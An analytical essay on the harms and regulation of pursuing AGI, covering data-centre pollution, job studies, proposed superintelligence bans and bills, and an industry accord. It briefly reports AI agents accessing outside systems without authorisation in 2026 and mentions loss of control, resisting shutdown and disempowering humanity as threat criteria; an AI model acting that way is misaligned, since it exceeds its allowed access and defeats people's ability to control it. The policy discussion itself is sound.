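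Google had proposed its data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, by 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the pursuit of AGI can't explain the original plan. American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. American golf courses use roughly thirty times as much. The power plants supplying the data centres consumed about twelve times as much water as the centres themselves, so the choice of power source often affects total water use more than the cooling design does.

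In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) warn against taking comfort from efficiency gains. They write that when a factory becomes more efficient, people tend to produce and consume more instead of saving the difference. AI fits this pattern so far, since the cost of a given answer has fallen steeply while total electricity use has risen.

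### Jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published the most widely discussed evidence of job losses, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025. They used payroll records for millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the task for them rather than to help them do it.

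The researchers compared young workers within the same firm, so a bad year for a whole company couldn't explain the result. Other causes are still possible, including the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, when technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back on new graduates first. Excluding technology firms left the pattern much the same, which weakens that explanation. But some of the decline seems to have started before many employers could have replaced anyone with a chatbot released in November 2022.

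Other studies from 2025 found very little effect on the labour market. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at how quickly Americans were moving between occupations and saw no clear disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time, but the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero.

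These findings are compatible with the Stanford result. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of the workforce, a 13 per cent fall in their employment reduces total employment by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which ordinary monthly changes would easily hide. Danish employers may also find it harder to cut staff, or be slower to see a reason to. The evidence gives new computer science graduates reason to worry, but it is too weak to support a forecast of mass unemployment.

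Narrow products could have caused all of this. A coding assistant that could do nothing else would still reduce the demand for junior programmers, just as spreadsheets reduced the demand for bookkeeping clerks. Future job loss, though, is the harm most closely tied to the aim of building AGI. A company that achieved AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it would have deliberately built a replacement for most workers. O'Neill and colleagues note that forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely, largely because AI researchers assume AGI will arrive, while most economists don't.

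### Sorting the causes

| Harm | What the aim adds | What scale or competition adds | What heavy industry does anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution near Memphis | A reason to build very large models | Haste to get power before the grid can supply it | Puts turbines without catalysts near poor districts and state borders |
| Injury to data workers | Training on almost everything online | Demand for quick, cheap labels | Moves unpleasant work to low-wage countries |
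| Electricity and water use | Part of the recent growth | Most of the recent growth | Competes with residents for local supplies |
| Lost jobs | The intention to replace most work | Pressure to cut staff before rivals do | Automates particular tasks |

The columns in this table are not independent, because the pursuit of AGI is one cause of the industry's scale. A firm that sells a narrow product should stop buying chips when the next one no longer pays for itself. A firm that believes the first company to build superintelligence will win everything has no such stopping point, as Zuckerberg's remark suggests. But Amazon, whose main interest is in renting computers to other businesses, has also been among the biggest builders of data centres, so ordinary demand must explain a good deal of the growth too. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, which would be difficult because there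 is no AI industry without the promise of AGI to compare this one with.

If Gebru and Torres are right that the builders' motives are ideological, a change of ideology might reduce the scale of what they build, but it would not fit turbines with catalysts to cut their emissions. O'Neill and colleagues blame an economy organised around growth. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expects AI to make a few people richer and most people poorer and blames "the capitalist system". This explanation fits the harms in the last column well. It also implies that companies would go on causing most of those harms even if they stopped pursuing AGI.

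### Benefits on the other side

Some benefits are at least as well measured as these harms. About 5,000 customer-support workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average when their company gave them an AI assistant, and novices gained about twice as much. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers and cut their reading work by 44 per cent. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion a year to its American users in 2024, beyond what those users paid for it.

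The mammogram reader and AlphaFold are narrow products. The other two figures come from general language models, so the ambition to build general AI deserves credit for some of the benefits. However, a survey answer about money is weaker evidence than a tumour on a scan, and none of these benefits depended on reaching AGI.

Qiang and colleagues value the deaths from the Memphis turbines at $49 million a year, about a two-thousandth of the benefit that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated. But most of the people who enjoy a chatbot don't live near the turbines, and a net gain to the country doesn't justify the harm to a resident with asthma, especially when a catalyst would remove most of the pollution and leave the chatbot just as useful. The comparison would be relevant if there were no other way to get the benefit.

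### Counting consequences without judging the aim

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes continued progress in AI as given and examines the risks, not whether anyone should build AGI. More than a hundred experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote it with support from over thirty countries and international organisations. They sort the risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions (including agents that act without authorisation, as some did in 2026) and wider effects on society, and assess the evidence for each.

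On jobs, they report no clear effect on total employment but early signs of weaker demand for new workers in some exposed occupations, which matches the studies above. They also consider what people lose by relying on AI. In Poland, doctors used to AI assistance during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of patients when they worked without it, compared with 28 per cent before they started using it. Critics of AGI rarely mention this kind of harm, which comes from a narrow tool that works well.

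This approach neglects the harm done in building the systems, such as turbine exhaust or the treatment of data workers. Bengio and his colleagues give that harm no chapter because they concentrate on the risks that new capabilities create, although their first full report, in January 2025, did have a section on the environment.

They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose bad rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. They are referring to fast-moving AI capabilities, but the dilemma also applies to an old pollutant. The first turbines reached Southaven in August 2025, but Qiang and colleagues did not publish their estimate of the deaths until November 2026, when permission for many of the turbines was only months from expiring.

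## Proposals to drop, prohibit or slow the pursuit

People who object to the pursuit of AGI have proposed dropping, prohibiting or slowing it. These proposals make different assumptions about whether the aim is coherent. Researchers can drop AGI as a goal simply because it gives them poor guidance. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define it, and a ban has little point unless somebody might build it. Companies that agree to slow down need some way to measure how fast they are progressing, even if they don't know exactly what they will end up building.

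### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want AI researchers to stop organising their field around a single guiding aim. They offer no definition of AGI, because they think the disagreement about its meaning is part of the problem. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

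1. *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word and assume that they agree. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who co-wrote the paper, told Tech Policy Press that when Masayoshi Son promises AGI to a president, she wonders what his listeners think he is talking about.
2. *Supercharging bad science.* A vague goal lets researchers claim more than they tested. One group said its model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to their wider visual context, which may have little to do with what people do when they imagine something.
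3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers present a choice about values as a technical one. One example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which doesn't examine the values behind its definition.
4. *Goal lottery.* Luck or money decides which goals people adopt. Neural networks came back into favour in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit them, after decades in which most researchers had neglected them.
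5. *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from doing many kinds of task to coping with data the system has never seen, and most papers don't say which they mean.
6. *Normalised exclusion.* The people a technology affects have no say in its goals. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. When reporters tested the app eight years later, it avoided the mistake by not identifying gorillas at all.

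The photo app was a narrow product, and its failure had nothing to do with AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that these problems exist throughout AI research, so their case depends on whether the goal of AGI makes them worse. They support this claim with arguments rather than measurements. Researchers could test part of it by comparing papers that name AGI as their goal with similar papers that don't, and counting how often each group defines its terms or states a hypothesis in advance.

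"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" recommends that researchers state their goals specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and give users, data workers and experts from other fields more influence over those goals. The first recommendation is close to Gebru and Torres's advice to build systems with well-defined purposes. Margaret Mitchell gives the example of an assistive technology company where she worked. Its goal was to help people, so its researchers had to ask what the technology was doing for those people, and an ambition to match human intelligence would have been a distraction.

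One reply is that AGI needs a better definition, and several groups have worked on one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that *Levels of AGI*, the DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, partly avoids the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They can't rule out that someone will do better. But they note that people often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the term is now too hyped for careful researchers to rescue.

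Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI. OpenAI has long claimed to be benefiting humanity, and Gebru and Torres complained that companies use that phrase to avoid scrutiny. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that researchers have well-established methods for finding out whether a product meets people's needs. That is true of a particular product and its users, but then the specific goals guide the research and the overarching one adds little.

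### Whether a vague goal can organise good research

In 1971 President Nixon signed the law that began the "war on cancer". Its aim was muddled, since cancer is many diseases with different causes, and nobody has achieved it. But the money paid for research into how genes make cells cancerous, which led to useful drugs. Scientists made progress towards a vague goal by breaking it down into questions they knew how to answer.

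The history of language models is similar. In 2017 researchers at Google designed the transformer, the kind of neural network that most language models now use, and tested it mainly on translation. The design came from pursuing a specific goal. OpenAI had the vaguer goal of building AGI, which gave it a reason to keep enlarging such networks, and it found that they could do many other things. This is evidence against the view that AGI is useless as a guide, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's money was better spent than it would have been on several smaller projects.

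Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against putting most of the field's computing power into one approach. Their example of neural networks shows what a field can lose when nearly everyone agrees about what is promising. But some abilities appear only in large models, and ten teams with a tenth of the computing power each might never find them.

Most researchers may not share the goal anyway. In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI, and about 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. But about 70 per cent opposed halting work on AGI until people could fully control it. The survey came out before GPT-5, and opinions may have shifted since.

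Two-thirds of the survey's respondents worked at universities, but companies own most of the computing power, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit gives industry an advantage in setting the field's goals. Their advice could therefore have little effect on how many data centres get built, even if it persuaded almost every academic.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would bind companies as well. The prohibition would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it.

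The institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The early signatories came from different professions and political camps, and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

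The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to accept when the Statement calls for a "prohibition", though he is right that many safety laws work in a similar way. A company may not sell a new drug, for example, until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe enough. But the regulator relies on trials of the drug itself. Under the Statement nobody could develop a superintelligence to test, so scientists would have to reach the required consensus from theory and from weaker systems. The Statement also leaves open who decides that a consensus exists. Given how long researchers have disagreed about AI, a prohibition with this condition could last for decades.

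*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) summarises a poll that the institute published on the second condition. In the poll, 64 per cent of the Americans surveyed thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5 per cent figure doesn't support that conclusion, because a person can want more regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first. The 64 per cent figure is much better evidence of public opinion on a ban.

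The Statement doesn't define superintelligence, but a note above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" such tasks. A machine that beat everyone at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence by Hardin's wording but not by the note's. The difference would matter a great deal in a law, but it hardly matters in a public appeal, which only has to express a shared worry.

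### How bills define the thing they would control

Legislators can ban a result without defining it if they know which action leads to it. In 2001 Britain banned human cloning by making it a crime to place in a woman an embryo that was not created by fertilisation, so legislators didn't have to define how similar two people must be for one to be a clone of the other. Nobody knows of a comparable step that turns an ordinary AI system into a superintelligence, so legislators have had to describe the finished machine or choose a rough proxy for it.

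Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, did both in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the U.S. Senate that September. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of the following characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
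- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

Like similar definitions, the middle condition doesn't specify which humans count or how to count tasks. A rough description is good enough here, because the bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. The programme would report to Congress and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise.

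The bill's duties apply to any system whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its developer would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, data and the model itself on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The roughly 770,000 chips at Colossus 2 would reach it in less than four days at the same rate.

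The bill uses the number of operations in training as a proxy for a model's ability. A company can calculate this number before it starts training, so it would know in advance whether the law applied. But the number is a poor guide to ability, and it gets worse as engineers learn to train equally good models with less computing. It also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers, which made a clear difference to o3's score on the ARC puzzles. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold or another test, but any change would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

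The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is far too broad. It includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", such as a chatbot answering in French after its user asked for English. If testers counted every such slip, the dangerous cases could be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

### A ban with prison sentences

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

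Their summary gives two definitions, and a system that met either one would be covered. One includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people define AGI in almost exactly this way. If current systems already have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature*, the proposal might make some products on sale today illegal.

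The words "easily be modified" extend the ban further. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's games nearly doubled when different software managed its memory. A prosecutor could call that software change an easy modification, although the model itself did not change.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a different description of the target from the sponsors, covering AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". "Match" and "exceed" mean very different things here, as do "most" and "a broad range". American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person couldn't tell what it forbids, so a ban with long prison sentences needs more precision than any of these phrases provides.

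The other definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the American government. This is a better target for a ban because it describes the danger directly and doesn't require comparing machine and human intelligence. A specialised system that could disable most of the world's power grids might qualify even if it were poor at other tasks, such as writing. Testing for this ability is difficult because it would be too dangerous to let a system try. Evaluators would have to infer it from related abilities, such as breaking into computers and resisting shutdown.

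Sanders and Casar would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new agency had written its rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply above 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about twice that many, yet GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The threshold thus covers models far below superintelligence. This suits people who want to stop well short of the danger, but it means the pause would affect many more companies than the ban.

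The House and Senate versions were both still in committee in November 2026. Democrats had just won both chambers, but unpassed bills will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, and the president strongly opposes it.

### When "superintelligence" means any AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents and public communications. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in American law. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which includes spam filters.

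The order's stated reason for the change is that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to the text reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. This uses the name of a disputed future machine to praise present ones. It also confuses the public argument. When Trump told the United Nations a week earlier, "We will only encourage superintelligence," he was talking about AI in general, but Casar answered him as if he had meant machines that surpass people.

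The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advises companies that the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on them. The order did give the president's science adviser until late November to draft a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the draft. If Congress adopted a definition broader or narrower than the current one, existing AI laws could cover different products.

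Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. According to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the accord uses "super intelligence" only in its title, so it doesn't define the term. It doesn't need a definition because it sets no limit on what the companies may build. The companies promise controls on their most advanced models, whether or not those models are called superintelligent.

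| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Note to the Statement, 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | A proposed prohibition |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Matches or exceeds humans in most domains, works autonomously, and might escape control | Studies and advice to Congress |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans in a broad range of domains, or could disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
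| Trump's order, 2026 | Anything American law calls artificial intelligence | The words that agencies use |
| White House accord, 2026 | No definition | Nothing |

### Slowing down

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the theme in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

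Coordinating the pace is much harder than admitting evaluators. Companies would need a measure of progress that all of them accept, and METR's time horizon is becoming unreliable for the strongest models. They could limit the growth of computing power instead. If the largest training run would otherwise grow fourfold each year and they agreed to let it only double, after three years it would be 8 times today's size rather than 64 times. Better methods would still get more out of each operation, so AI progress would slow by less than the growth in computing power. American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products risk prosecution unless the government permits it.

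The White House accord adopted part of the first idea. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team would check the controls, an independent outsider would check them again, and a board committee would receive the reports. None of these layers limits the pace of development. The reporter Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

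According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders's office defended the bill by citing incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got into outside systems without authorisation. It added that AI companies had promised to pause if their systems became hard to control, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to back this up. That was too harsh, since OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of September, Business Today reported that OpenAI had also cancelled the launch of a new model over safety concerns. But these decisions covered only OpenAI's own products, and nothing obliged its competitors to wait.

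### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns about its own product also tells investors that the product is powerful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly write that the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "generality" let interested parties project "utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto AGI to support their calls for more power and resources. Regulation can also help the leading companies, because a large firm can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor.

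A self-interested warning can still be true. A locksmith gains when people worry about burglars, but that isn't evidence that burglars don't exist. It does make his word weak evidence, so his customers should look at the crime figures.

One way to judge whether a builder's warning is sincere is to look at what the builder gives up. Companies gave up very little by signing the accord, and its text says the controls will give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence", which also helps sales. Cancelling a launch is more convincing because the company gives up revenue. It also counts against the charge of utopianism, since a company that thought the promised future excused any present harm would have gone ahead.

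The advertising objection is much weaker against warnings from people who want the work to stop. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes two supporters of the ban who work at companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should be "playing such games". Speaking for himself, the Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz thought that the current path would most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. They may be wrong about the danger, but they are unlikely to be promoting their employers' most ambitious project by supporting a law that would end it.
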